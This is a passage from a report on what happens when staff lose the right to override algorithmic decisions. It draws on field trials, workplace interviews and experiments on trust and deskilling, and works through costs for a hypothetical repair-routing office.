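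The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall because they lowered the profit on mature and declining products, which make up most car parts. For products in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent.

A new product has little sales history for a model to learn from, but the retailer's buyers could also learn about demand from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its replacement parts come through dealerships, which buy them from the original manufacturers. These manufacturers therefore see early which parts are selling, and Kesavan and Kushwaha learned through interviews that the retailer's buyers talk to them regularly. This private information is a likely reason for the gain, although the interviews cannot show that the profitable overrides came from these conversations.

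A company that looked only at the overall figure would end staff overrides and lose the gain on new products. It could instead keep overrides for products with little sales history. In a routing office, the equivalent of a new product might be a type of case that the model has rarely seen.

### Blocking the overrides that look worst

Product age is a simple way to separate good overrides from bad ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised trials of a more general method at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets Zalando's discounts separately for each country. Category managers, who each follow one part of the product range, can propose a lower price than the algorithm's. They know a lot about fashion trends, but they apply the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

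The researchers ranked the managers' proposals by the difference in predicted profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. One trial covered only the worse half of the ranking, about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando silently blocked the proposals for a random part of this group. Blocking them raised prices by about 30 percent and reduced sales by 65 percent, but increased profit by 237 percent. The percentage increase in profit looks so large partly because these products earned little at the managers' prices, and some lost money.

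The other trial lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group. Among the products that managers had tried to discount, profit fell by an estimated 13 percent, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The effect again varied among overrides. Blocking the better-ranked half lowered profit by 32 percent. Blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise it by about 10 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

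An algorithm's forecasts can identify good overrides, even though an override is supposed to add what the algorithm does not know. Huelden and colleagues suggest that this is because Zalando's software has built-in limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change, which prevent sudden mistakes. A manager who is confident about a product can go beyond those limits, and sometimes the forecasts support the move. If this is right, some of the better overrides were valuable because they relaxed a rule, and an organisation might get part of the same benefit by changing the rule.

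The ranking worked on average, but it could still block some of the overrides that contain the most private information. An override may rank badly because the manager knows something the forecasts miss.

### How a cap changes which overrides staff make

A cap on overrides lets staff choose which ones to make. The vending-machine trial by Zhao and colleagues involved 553 workers at a retailer with more than 59,000 machines. It compared workers limited to two reductions per machine with workers who could override the software freely and workers who could not override it.

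| Override right | Inventory compared with no overrides | Sales compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95 percent lower | 1.19 percent lower |
| Two reductions per machine | 1.28 percent lower | No loss |

Unrestricted overrides reduced stock but also lost sales, so they raised profit only if the savings in holding costs exceeded the profit those sales would have made. The cap on overrides kept about two-thirds of the stock reduction without losing sales.

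If workers under the cap had made fewer overrides of the same quality as before, the 1.28 percent cut in inventory should have come with a fall in sales of roughly 0.8 percent. Sales did not suffer, so the workers must have chosen better products to override. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by estimating the effect on the products whose quantities workers changed.

When overrides are unlimited, staff give up almost nothing by making one except the effort it takes. A worker who slightly suspects that a machine has too much iced tea may as well reduce the order. Under a cap of two changes, reducing that order uses up one of them, so the worker has to consider whether another product needs it more. Staff will drop their weak hunches first, provided that they can tell which ones are weak.

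This condition can be hard to meet, as the invented office shows. Suppose a cap of 20 overrides per clerk per month halved the total from 800 to 400. If clerks gave up overrides at random, the gain from overrides, before checking costs, would fall from €76,000 to €38,000. If they instead used all 400 to move cases to the specialist, the cap would do better than unlimited overrides only if at least 175 of those cases were urgent. Clerks now move 630 cases to the specialist, of which 200 are urgent, so they would have to keep seven in eight of their successes while giving up nearly half of their mistakes.

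The condition is so strict because a missed urgent case does ten times as much harm as a needless referral. If both errors were equally harmful, the office's overrides would do more harm than good, and even a cap that removed them at random would help. A cap is therefore safest where the benefit of a good override is only slightly larger than the harm of a bad one. A cap would not save any checking time, because clerks would still read every case.

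Workers restocking a vending machine can also compare all its products before they choose, whereas a clerk usually has to decide on one case before the next arrives, and so has to keep some overrides in reserve, as in the threshold rule that Pokharel and colleagues derived. Their data suggest that caseworkers respond to scarcity. When people leave a service and free up places, caseworkers direct more of their overrides to it. This uses the places, but it doesn't show that the overrides go to the people who would gain most.

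The cap worked best for experienced workers, growth-stage products and products with high incentives. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a policy that tailored the override right, which raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 percent. The retailer has not yet shown that such a policy works outside a simulation.

### Replacing human underwriters

In lending, staff can have their own reasons to depart from a model. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that introduced software in 2013 to underwrite loans, meaning to decide whether to lend and on what terms. The lender randomly assigned about two million applications to either the software or a human underwriter, and these led to about 140,000 loans.

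The software's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, and their borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. Profit per loan excludes any business the lender lost by charging more, so the company's overall gain could have been smaller.

According to the later journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans in the trial, but software did better on complex and risky ones. People might have been expected to do better on those loans because they can interpret an unusual credit history.

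A lending rule is part of the reason. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125 percent of the car's value. It also competed for each loan in an auction, so an underwriter who wanted to win could offer a low rate to a risky borrower just below the limit. Human underwriters did offer lower rates there, to borrowers with weaker credit records. After three years, the software's loans just below the limit had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans.

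*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trial that added discretion instead of removing or limiting it. The trial covered 428 companies that sell goods on credit and use a model to set each customer's credit limit. A random half received an on-screen slider for adjusting the model's limit, while the rest kept only the limited discretion they already had to depart from it.

Companies with the slider had less risky customer portfolios, but only because they did better with the most obscure borrowers, private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for private firms that were on social media. When companies competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk and won more orders. Measuring only late payments would have made this look like bad judgement, although some companies may have deliberately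 accepted more risk to win orders.

### When discretion is worth keeping

The trials differ too much to compare their percentages, but readers can compare where discretion helped and where it did harm.

| Trial | Where discretion helped | Where discretion did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Case assignment in Peru | Probably in complex cases | No group of cases identified |
| Car parts | New products | Mature and declining products |
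| Zalando | Better-ranked overrides | Worse-ranked overrides |
| Vending machines | Under a cap, especially for new products and experienced workers | Sales fell when overrides were free |
| Car loans | No group of loans identified | Complex loans and those just below a lending limit |
| Trade credit | The most obscure borrowers | Credit risk rose where companies competed for a customer |

Discretion is most valuable where staff have information that the model lacks. Car-parts buyers got it from their suppliers, and Peru's managers from working with their analysts every day. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* offers similar evidence from a store chain, where managers often ordered more of popular items than the software recommended. They said in interviews that they were anticipating demand it had not yet detected. This advantage can shrink as models gain data. Costello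 and colleagues interpret their social media result this way, since a borrower's online presence gave the model usable information.

The complexity of a case is a poor guide to whether staff have information the software lacks. Complex cases in Peru seem to have suffered when managers lost their say, but human underwriters did worst on complex loans. The managers knew something about the people who would do the work. A complicated loan application makes the outcome harder to predict, but doesn't necessarily give the underwriter any more information than the software has.

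Many overrides are likely to be noise where staff have no separate source of information and the model has a long record to learn from, as with mature car parts. A cap on overrides can reduce this noise, because staff who must choose will drop their weakest guesses. It does much less about conflicting interests, since an underwriter with only a few overrides would probably use them on the loans that most needed a favourable rate to win the auction. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern without a randomised trial. Loan officers added more to an AI system's recommendations when they used information that is hard to record, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

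Most of these trials were short. Zalando's lasted about two weeks, and blocking discounts left the company with more unsold clothes, which it may later have had to sell for even less. The slider study followed lending for only three months after the feature appeared. In Peru, the gap between the groups widened until around the end of the year, but the agency was also unusually busy. Ferreira and Cermeño León could not measure longer-term effects on learning, morale or analyst retention.

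Zalando's managers also did not know that the company was blocking their overrides, so they had no reason to change how they worked. Hiding the block is a good way to measure the value of the overrides themselves, but a permanent, open ban could have further effects. Car-parts buyers whose overrides no longer counted might stop asking suppliers what was selling, and the company would lose information that it had also used for other purposes.

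## How removal changes workload and trust

A model keeps making mistakes after staff lose the right to correct them. In the hypothetical office, it would still send 1,000 cases a month to the wrong queue, and somebody would have to deal with the ones that people noticed. Removing override changes who finds a mistake, how late they find it and how much work it takes to fix. It also affects how much people trust the model, and people who distrust it look for ways around it.

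### Following one case

Take the damp-patch report again. The clerk, the tenant or the visiting repairer may notice that it is in the wrong queue.

| Who notices | With the override right | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk, on the first day | Moves the report within a minute | Never sees the report |
| The tenant, when the ceiling sags | Rings the office, and a clerk moves the report during the call | Rings the office, and a clerk logs a complaint |
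| The repairer, on the visit | Rings a clerk, who sends the plumber that day | Closes the job and opens a new report, which the model routes again |

While clerks can override the routing, correcting a misrouted report takes little office time, even when the error is found late. After the override is removed, the complaints desk has to read the file, decide whether the tenant is right and find somebody with the authority to send a plumber, and the leak continues in the meantime. A repairer who opens a new report puts the case through the same model that misrouted it.

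When clerks can override the routing, they spend a minute on every case. After override is removed, most cases need no clerk time for routing, but misrouted cases take much more work to deal with. Tenants do some of that work, and the office does not record their time.

### The office's hours

We assume that people notice 60 percent of misrouted cases, whether or not staff can override the routing, and that each noticed error takes staff 20 minutes to repair.

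| | With overrides | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 167 hours | None |
| Misrouted cases | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Noticed errors | 660 | 600 |
| Repairs at 20 minutes each | 220 hours | 200 hours |
| Total | 387 hours | 200 hours |

Removing human override saves 187 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job. Nearly all of the saving comes from staff no longer checking cases, so a ban on overrides that left staff reading every case would save only 20 hours.

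The least certain figure is the 20 minutes per repair after removal. A repair is quick when a clerk can move the case, but it may take much longer when it needs a complaint, a review and a second visit. If the 600 repairs averaged about 39 minutes, they would take up the whole 387 hours, and with any longer average, removal would add work. The saving would also disappear if 160 repairs took 90 minutes each and the other 440 still took 20. Slow repairs are plausible because removal leaves an extra 180 urgent cases in the standard queue each month.

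The measured saving also depends on which desks are counted. Suppose the clerks at the first desk now make all the repairs, and the complaints desk takes them over after removal. The first desk's work on checks and repairs falls by 387 hours, while the complaints desk gains 200 hours of work. A manager who measured only the first desk would report about twice the true saving, and the complaints desk would need more than one extra full-time employee.

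Repair hours can also fall because people notice fewer errors. If nobody reads cases at the start, people might notice only 40 percent of the errors. Repairs would then take 133 hours instead of 200, and the office would seem to have saved another 67 hours, but 200 more misrouted cases would go unnoticed.

The hours are a small part of the decision. At €40 an hour, the 187 hours are worth about €7,500 a month, roughly a tenth of the €76,000 that the overrides gain through better routing.

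### Where the repair work goes

Workplace studies describe this shift in work but have not measured how much time it takes. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The five finance workers had to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. A banker said refused customers asked her why, because she was the person sitting in front of them, and she then had to work out what they could do next. A loan officer described two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologize to the second.

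Staff still spend time on refused loans, but they spend it explaining decisions they did not make. Two branch managers mentioned bankruptcies that followed natural disasters or events involving medical insurance, where they thought the software had missed something important. The software gave them few ways to record such circumstances or change the result. The interviews concern staff with little say over the decision and do not compare the same staff before and after losing an override right, so they show what kind of work appears but not how much.

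Amazon's warehouse staffing software moves workers between areas as package volume changes. IT之家 reports a manager's complaint that these automatic moves left packages circulating through the building instead of going through at the first attempt. Others said workers could not take new tasks for a time while separate systems synchronised. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's account of the same Business Insider reporting, puts the software's projected savings at nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon calls its savings figures theoretical because the software is still on trial. A realistic figure would have to subtract the time spent handling packages twice.

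Amazon's retail division went much further in limiting staff changes. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, traces "hands off the wheel" back to 2012. Amazon's vendor managers decided how much of a brand's goods to buy, where to store them and what to pay. Machine-learning scientists developed forecasts for these decisions and tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders. At first, vendor managers saw the forecasts in their usual tools and took them into account. From 2015, senior managers set high targets for the share of actions that staff should leave entirely to the software. Some manual changes then needed a category manager's approval.

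Some of the work moved to suppliers. Makers of handbags and phone accessories used to call their vendor manager at Amazon to propose a short-term sale. According to the Los Angeles Times, they now entered the offer in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many items it would buy. The newspaper reports that software took over thousands of hours of work, but it doesn't say how much time suppliers spent on the portal or how many deals they could have saved by talking to a vendor manager.

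The programme is also a good argument for repairing errors centrally. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* describes a bad software forecast for white socks, which ought to be easy to predict. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, ordered a review of the input data, which found 58,000 colour categories because of misspellings and non-standard spellings. Forecasts returned to normal once the team standardised the colours. A vendor manager who could override the software might have corrected only the sock order, leaving the same fault to spoil other forecasts.

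An hour spent finding the cause of an error can save many hours of overrides. But somebody has to recognise that the output is wrong, and somebody else has to find out why. Herbrich's team had between a few dozen and more than 100 scientists, while an office with 20 staff that buys its model may have to send the supplier a request and wait.

### Relief from checking

Checking can be unrewarding work, so staff may welcome its removal for reasons besides the time saved. In the invented office, 92 percent of checks change nothing. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they supervised an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

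The tutors mostly found the task tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way. They disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and other tutors, and not knowing whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the work more interesting. They also added a way to share examples with colleagues, which the tutors valued. Neither change resolved their doubt about whether the feedback mattered. The feedback had changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality before exposing students to changes based on it.

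This evidence comes from only eight tutors in one course, who reviewed conversations after students had read them and so could not override anything. Still, their experience suggests that some of the burden of checking comes from never learning what happened to one's corrections. An office could reduce that burden by telling clerks what happened to theirs, without removing their right to override.

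People can trust a model's forecasts and still regret losing the interesting part of their job to it. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amazon's retail staff were happy to hand over chores such as maintaining inventory spreadsheets, and that their faith in the software grew as it improved. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, called it "a better model". But she told Kantrowitz that buyers had lost the freedom to order as they used to, including for the big holidays, when deciding what to order had taken up much of her time.

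### Workarounds and the data they spoil

A clerk who is no longer allowed to reroute a tenant's report of a "damp patch" can still reword it as "water pouring through the ceiling", and the model will then probably send the emergency plumber. This gets the tenant the right service but leaves the office with a false record.

Suppose clerks did this for the 200 urgent cases a month that they now correct by overriding the model. The log would show no overrides. Misrouted cases would fall from 1,000 to 800, so the model's error rate would appear to drop from 10 to 8 percent although nobody had improved it, and managers might well credit the ban. Anyone who later used the descriptions to retrain the model, or to estimate how many ceilings leak badly, would be relying on invented symptoms. The office would also save less time than managers thought, because clerks would still have to read cases to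 know which ones to edit.

Official overrides leave better evidence than edited descriptions, because the log records both the model's route and the clerk's. Once a clerk has edited the description, there may be no record of the model's original route.

Managers at some Amazon warehouses assigned more people than the software recommended, exploited gaps in its rules and altered time records to hide hours. The altered records make it look as if fewer people handled the packages than really did. Anyone who plans staffing from them will tend to plan for too few workers, which will give managers more reason to hide hours. Managers said the software overreacted to brief dips in volume, and the false records make it harder to find out whether they were right.

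Amazon briefly tried enforcing the software's staffing decisions. Soon after the first test, one warehouse manager asked for enforcement to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn it off temporarily. Managers couldn't adjust individual decisions, but they could still get all of them suspended, which is a much cruder form of override. This is the only account in this report of warehouse managers losing the right to depart from the software. It relies on leaked messages and includes no measurements of workload. Amazon says the messages came from a handful of managers in a channel meant for feedback on the pilot.

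Compliance can fade even where people don't tamper with data. A crew member at a restaurant or café chain told Lee and colleagues that staff followed the automated scheduling system for a while after an inspector complained, then went back to doing what they preferred. Another said that somebody now came in once a week to check. Such checks also take time. If the invented office spent two hours a month per clerk on enforcing the ban, it would use up 40 of the 187 hours it had saved.

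Workarounds can also burden colleagues. A supply-chain analyst in the same study complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work. The complaint is reasonable where tasks depend on each other. A clerk who exaggerates one report pushes other urgent cases down the plumber's list, and nobody can compare their actual urgency because the record doesn't show the exaggeration.

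Workers find ways around rules even when they never had the right to override automated decisions. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied Amazon warehouse workers for two years, observed their online communities and interviewed 16 of them. Software tracked the workers' pace through devices and barcodes. The records did not always match the work done, and someone then had to resolve the difference. Workers had also developed "tricks" for dealing with the tracking.

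Cheon and Erickson connect these tricks to what the sociologist Michael Burawoy called work games. The factory workers Burawoy studied competed to beat their quotas, partly to make a dull job bearable, and their employer gained from the extra output. So a workaround is not always an attempt to resist management. But the warehouse study concerns jobs that had little autonomy from the start, so it cannot be used to estimate how many workarounds would follow if an office withdrew a right its staff were used to.

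### People who use a model's forecasts

Experiments on trust show more clearly how a small amount of control affects it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real school students on a maths test. Participants had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model used the same facts, and all participants learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

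In a group that had to choose between their own forecasts and a model's unaltered ones, 32 percent chose the model. In a group that could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it. In a third group, which could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts entirely, much like a capped override, 73 percent chose it. The people with some control also predicted more accurately, because more of them relied on the model.

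An online experiment with 816 people then tested how much control people needed in order to choose the model. When they could not change its forecasts, 47 percent chose it. That share rose to 71 percent when they could adjust forecasts by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and to 68 percent when they could adjust them by up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles barely reduces a typical error of 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have valued having some control, almost regardless of how much.

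Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people dislike relying on something they know will make mistakes, and feel better about it if they can step in when it seems wrong. In their third experiment, 818 people were first assigned to use a model's forecasts for ten students. Half had to submit the forecasts unchanged, and the others could adjust them, either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it for the next round, even after learning how large their errors had been.

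Unlike most of the workplace studies, these experiments vary the override right directly. But no participant lost a right they had used for months, and none had a job at stake. In the first two experiments, participants could also reject the model completely, and limited control helped largely by persuading them not to. In an office where cases go straight from the model to the queue, the model's routes take effect whatever the clerks think of the model.

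The finding therefore matters most where staff can still avoid the model, either openly by ignoring a recommendation or through workarounds such as falsifying its inputs. A small override allowance could then increase the model's influence, because staff who can officially change a few routes may be more willing to leave the rest alone. This is a plausible reason to prefer a cap on overrides to a ban, in addition to the better choice of overrides seen in the vending-machine trial. However, participants in these experiments could not falsify the model's inputs, so the experiments do not test whether an allowance prevents workarounds.

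### People who receive the work

A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba seems at first to contradict this. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers who collect ordered goods from the shelves. Half received their lists of items from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and half from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so only the apparent source differed.

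UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes the 2019 experiment, which involved 50 hourly workers and nearly 4,500 lists of about 20 items each. In one group, a manager handed workers their lists, which implied that the manager had a say in who got what. Workers in the other group scanned a barcode instead. The researchers made sure that the lists were equally difficult.

Over 15 days, the workers who thought an algorithm was assigning their lists rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and worked 15.6 to 17.9 percent faster. The gain was greatest among workers who said they were especially sensitive to fairness. A second experiment with other warehouse workers had similar results, and Americans asked online to imagine the same situation also considered the algorithm fairer. But fifty workers is a small sample, and some online experiments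 by other researchers have found no advantage, or even lower performance, under automated management.

The two sets of experimental results are compatible because the participants had different concerns. Dietvorst's participants used a forecast and earned more if it was accurate, so they wanted a way to deal with its mistakes. Alibaba's workers received tasks rather than forecasts, and they had reason to care whether a manager was giving the easy lists to favourites. People may want to be able to adjust a prediction they have to make a little, but prefer that nobody can change the work they are assigned.

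In the invented office, clerks use the model's choice and specialists receive the cases. Overrides now send 430 needless referrals a month to the specialists, who may suspect that clerks are passing on cases they find troublesome. The specialists could welcome a ban on overrides while the clerks resent it. A survey of all staff might then show no change in average trust, even though trust had risen in one group and fallen in the other.

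Fair treatment was also simple to define in the Alibaba experiment, because any worker could collect any list. Dividing work evenly is less helpful where skill matters, as it probably did in the Peruvian trial by Ferreira and Cermeño León. The agency's analysts might have thought an even division fairer and still have been less able to finish their cases.

Workers can also lose confidence in an algorithm's fairness when they see a pattern they cannot explain. The crew member who described the return to old habits had noticed that the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. He wondered whether it was rewarding speed or skill, but could not find out. When a manager assigns the stations, a worker can at least ask the manager. The crew member also said he missed the contact with managers and colleagues that the system had replaced. The workers in Bai and colleagues' study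 had an algorithm for 15 days, a short time to notice such a pattern.

### Trust when managers can correct the result

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025. In the telecoms and finance sectors, 81.3 percent faced constant voice recording, which usually includes software that rates each call's sentiment. Union representatives from eight call centres said in interviews that these ratings could affect variable pay by up to 40 percent.

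In a study of software that scores employees' calls, workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge a bad score and have a manager correct it than where this was difficult. This fits the idea that people tolerate an algorithm's mistakes better if somebody can correct them, even if they can't do so themselves. But the software does not route cases, and no employer in the study tested the effect of removing managers' right to correct scores. Workplaces that offer reviews may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the difference.

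Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 call-centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece during 2022 and early 2023. The workers mostly attributed their concerns about the new technology to the company's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers. Many of the British interviewees belonged to a union, which may have influenced how they described their employer. If this pattern is general, staff will judge the removal of overrides partly by what they already think of the people who ordered it. Staff in one office could see the ban as protection against favouritism, while staff in another could see it as preparation for job cuts.

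Supervisors are in a particularly awkward position because they receive decisions from the software and pass them on to their teams. Lee and colleagues cite a separate study of frontline supervisors who take responsibility for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. Lee and colleagues also interviewed a recruitment director, who said that a recommendation became the team's starting point and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. The director still had a formal right to override the recommendation, but agreeing was easier, even for someone who doubted it. An office that interprets such agreement as trust may withdraw the override right because it believes nobody wants it.

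## What staff and the model stop learning

Clerks who cannot override the model are more likely to stop judging cases for themselves, because their opinion no longer affects where a case goes. If they agree with every route, they may trust the model or they may have stopped judging. The office also loses the corrections that helped it find the model's mistakes. Error counts from the first few months may not show either loss.

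### How an override teaches

A clerk learns from a disagreement with the model in four steps. For the damp-patch report, they are:

1. The clerk reads the report and forms a judgement. The water probably comes from the burst pipe upstairs, so the case is urgent.
2. The clerk sees that the model has chosen the standard queue.
3. The clerk commits to one of the two routes and sends the emergency plumber.
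4. The plumber reports what caused the damp, and the clerk finds out whether the judgement was right.

The clerk has more reason to act on similar calls in future if the plumber finds a leak, and learns to leave them alone if the plumber finds only condensation.

Under a ban on overrides, clerks can still form an opinion and see the model's choice, but they no longer have to commit to a route, which is the third step. They are also likely to think less carefully in the first step, because their opinion changes nothing. They then learn less from the outcome because they made no firm prediction to compare it with. If staff no longer see the case at all, they lose all four steps.

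The fourth step is often missing even where staff can override freely. A clerk moves the report, the plumber closes the job in another system, and nobody tells the clerk what the plumber found. A clerk who makes 480 overrides a year without hearing the results has no feedback to help improve later decisions.

Even outcome feedback does not guarantee learning. In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022), 291 people in Britain chose between a risky and a safe investment 60 times. Each time, they saw the opinions of four "experts", whose reliability depended on the state of the economy. Participants had to work out this pattern from the results they saw after every choice. About half also saw a forecast, which they could overrule, from a model that was right about 85 percent of the time. After 30 choices, the researchers took the model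 away without warning.

| Share of choices that were the most profitable | First 30 choices | Last 30 choices |
|---|---|---|
| People who started with the model | 71.7 percent | 61.9 percent |
| People who never had the model | 60.2 percent | 65.1 percent |

People who were given the model did better while they had it, but did worse than the others after it was removed. While using it, they overruled it less and less and got no better at spotting its mistakes. They could override the model and received full feedback on outcomes, so the third and fourth steps were in place. But they saw the forecast alongside the experts' opinions, which made it easy to skip the first step, forming their own judgement.

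The model's first forecast was wrong for 12 percent of its users, about 18 people. They overruled the model more often afterwards, and after it was removed, they did as well as people who had never used it. The group is small, and its advantage over the other users is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. But chance alone decided who saw an early mistake, so the result is a reason to show new staff some of the model's errors in their first week.

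### How many disagreements a clerk meets

Before the override is removed, each of the 20 clerks in the invented office checks 500 cases a month and disagrees with the model on 40 of them. If the office withdraws the override right but asks staff for shadow decisions on 5 percent of cases, each clerk makes 25 shadow decisions a month. At the same 8 percent disagreement rate, each clerk disagrees with the model on two of them.

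| Per clerk, per month | With overrides | With shadow decisions on 5 percent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases judged | 500 | 25 |
| Disagreements with the model | 40 | 2 |
| Disagreements in which the clerk is right | 17.5 | About 0.9 |
| Urgent cases that the model missed and the clerk caught | 10 | 0.5 |
| Urgent cases that the clerk wrongly placed in the standard queue | 1 | 0.05 |

A clerk would need 20 months of shadow decisions to see as many disagreements as in one month of ordinary work. In those 20 months, the clerk would make the most serious mistake, wrongly moving an urgent case to the standard queue, about once. Some clerks would leave the job before they had made that mistake and learned from it.

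The estimate of two disagreements a month may be too low. Recommendations influenced the bail judges in Albright's study, so clerks who judged before seeing the model's choice would probably disagree with it more than 8 percent of the time.

The office could also choose cases that are more likely to cause disagreement. If clerks disagreed with the model on 30 percent of cases near its cut-off, a clerk who reviewed 25 such cases a month would disagree with it on seven or eight. But clerks would stop practising on cases the model treats as clear-cut, and a serious mistake there would be unexpected.

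### Starting work without the right to overrule

Clerks hired after an office bans overrides will never have had the right to override. The closest evidence on them comes from an experiment by Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong with 161 participants, described in University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation*. Ma explained the design in *AI made better with a human touch*, published by the trade magazine HRD. Participants played a production manager who had to match output to unknown demand, and making too much or too little reduced profit. An algorithm supplied a decision, which one group could overrule from the start and the other only in the second half of the experiment.

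The group with early authority learned much more. Delaying the authority also reduced motivation, which may have limited learning further.

The effect of incentive pay depended on when people received the authority to overrule the algorithm. Participants who had it from the start learned faster if their pay depended on performance. When participants received it later, incentive pay drew their attention to the algorithm's flaws before they could do anything about them. Ma told HRD that this "bothered them and distracted from learning the main task". A bonus for accurate routing could therefore hinder learning in an office where clerks can see the model's mistakes but cannot change a route.

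Neither account gives the size of these effects. The experiment's participants were also new to the task, and they received the right to override late rather than having it taken away, so the results are better evidence of how new clerks would learn under a ban than of what experienced clerks would forget.

People who are free to overrule a system may still experiment little. In *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, participants could decide how much weight to give an AI's advice when making predictions. Those with full freedom tended to stay close to the weight they first chose. A clerk with an unlimited right to override can settle into a habit in the same way, and the right then leads to little new learning.

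### Whether experienced staff lose their skills

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a research review, distinguishes between failing to acquire a skill ("never-skilling") and losing one ("deskilling"). The evidence for never-skilling is stronger because it includes randomised experiments. In one that the review cites, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised with or without an AI tutor. Those with unrestricted access got practice grades 48 percent higher than the control group's, but scored 17 percent lower in an exam without the tutor. In another, 52 software developers learned to use a new programming library. Those with AI assistance averaged about 50 percent in a later quiz, against 67 percent for the others.

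The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen, which they used on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or cancer in 28.4 percent of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The margin of error on this six-point drop is about 4.5 points either way.

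Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the tool and were less motivated and less focused without it. But the number of examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The patients were also somewhat different. The drop persisted after adjusting for their age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. Zhou also points out that the study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which can affect how much they find. Without those data, nobody can rule out that doctors were working faster.

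Two further results make skill loss less certain. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. When doctors used the tool, they found adenomas or cancers in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the rate before they had it. Loss of skill could explain that rate even if the tool helped, but so could a change in patients or a faster pace of work.

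The Polish study is observational, and it does not test the removal of an override because the AI only assisted the doctors, who could ignore any mark on the screen. The study is relevant to routing mainly because it raises the possibility that even people with decades of experience lose some skill within months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the field evidence for such losses as this one contested study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

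There is even less evidence on whether people regain lost skills. In the investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues, people who had lost access to the model were five or six points behind the others at first and about one point behind by the end. The narrower gap might reflect recovery, although their own performance did not improve significantly over the period. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is the easiest kind of skill loss to fix, because tests reveal it and the remedy is to resume practice. That is plausible for a clerk who routed cases for ten years, but one who never learned to route them has no skill to regain.

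Researchers also have to separate the effect of using AI from existing differences between people who use it and people who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been slower from the start. An office that compares its heavy and light users of a model will have the same problem.

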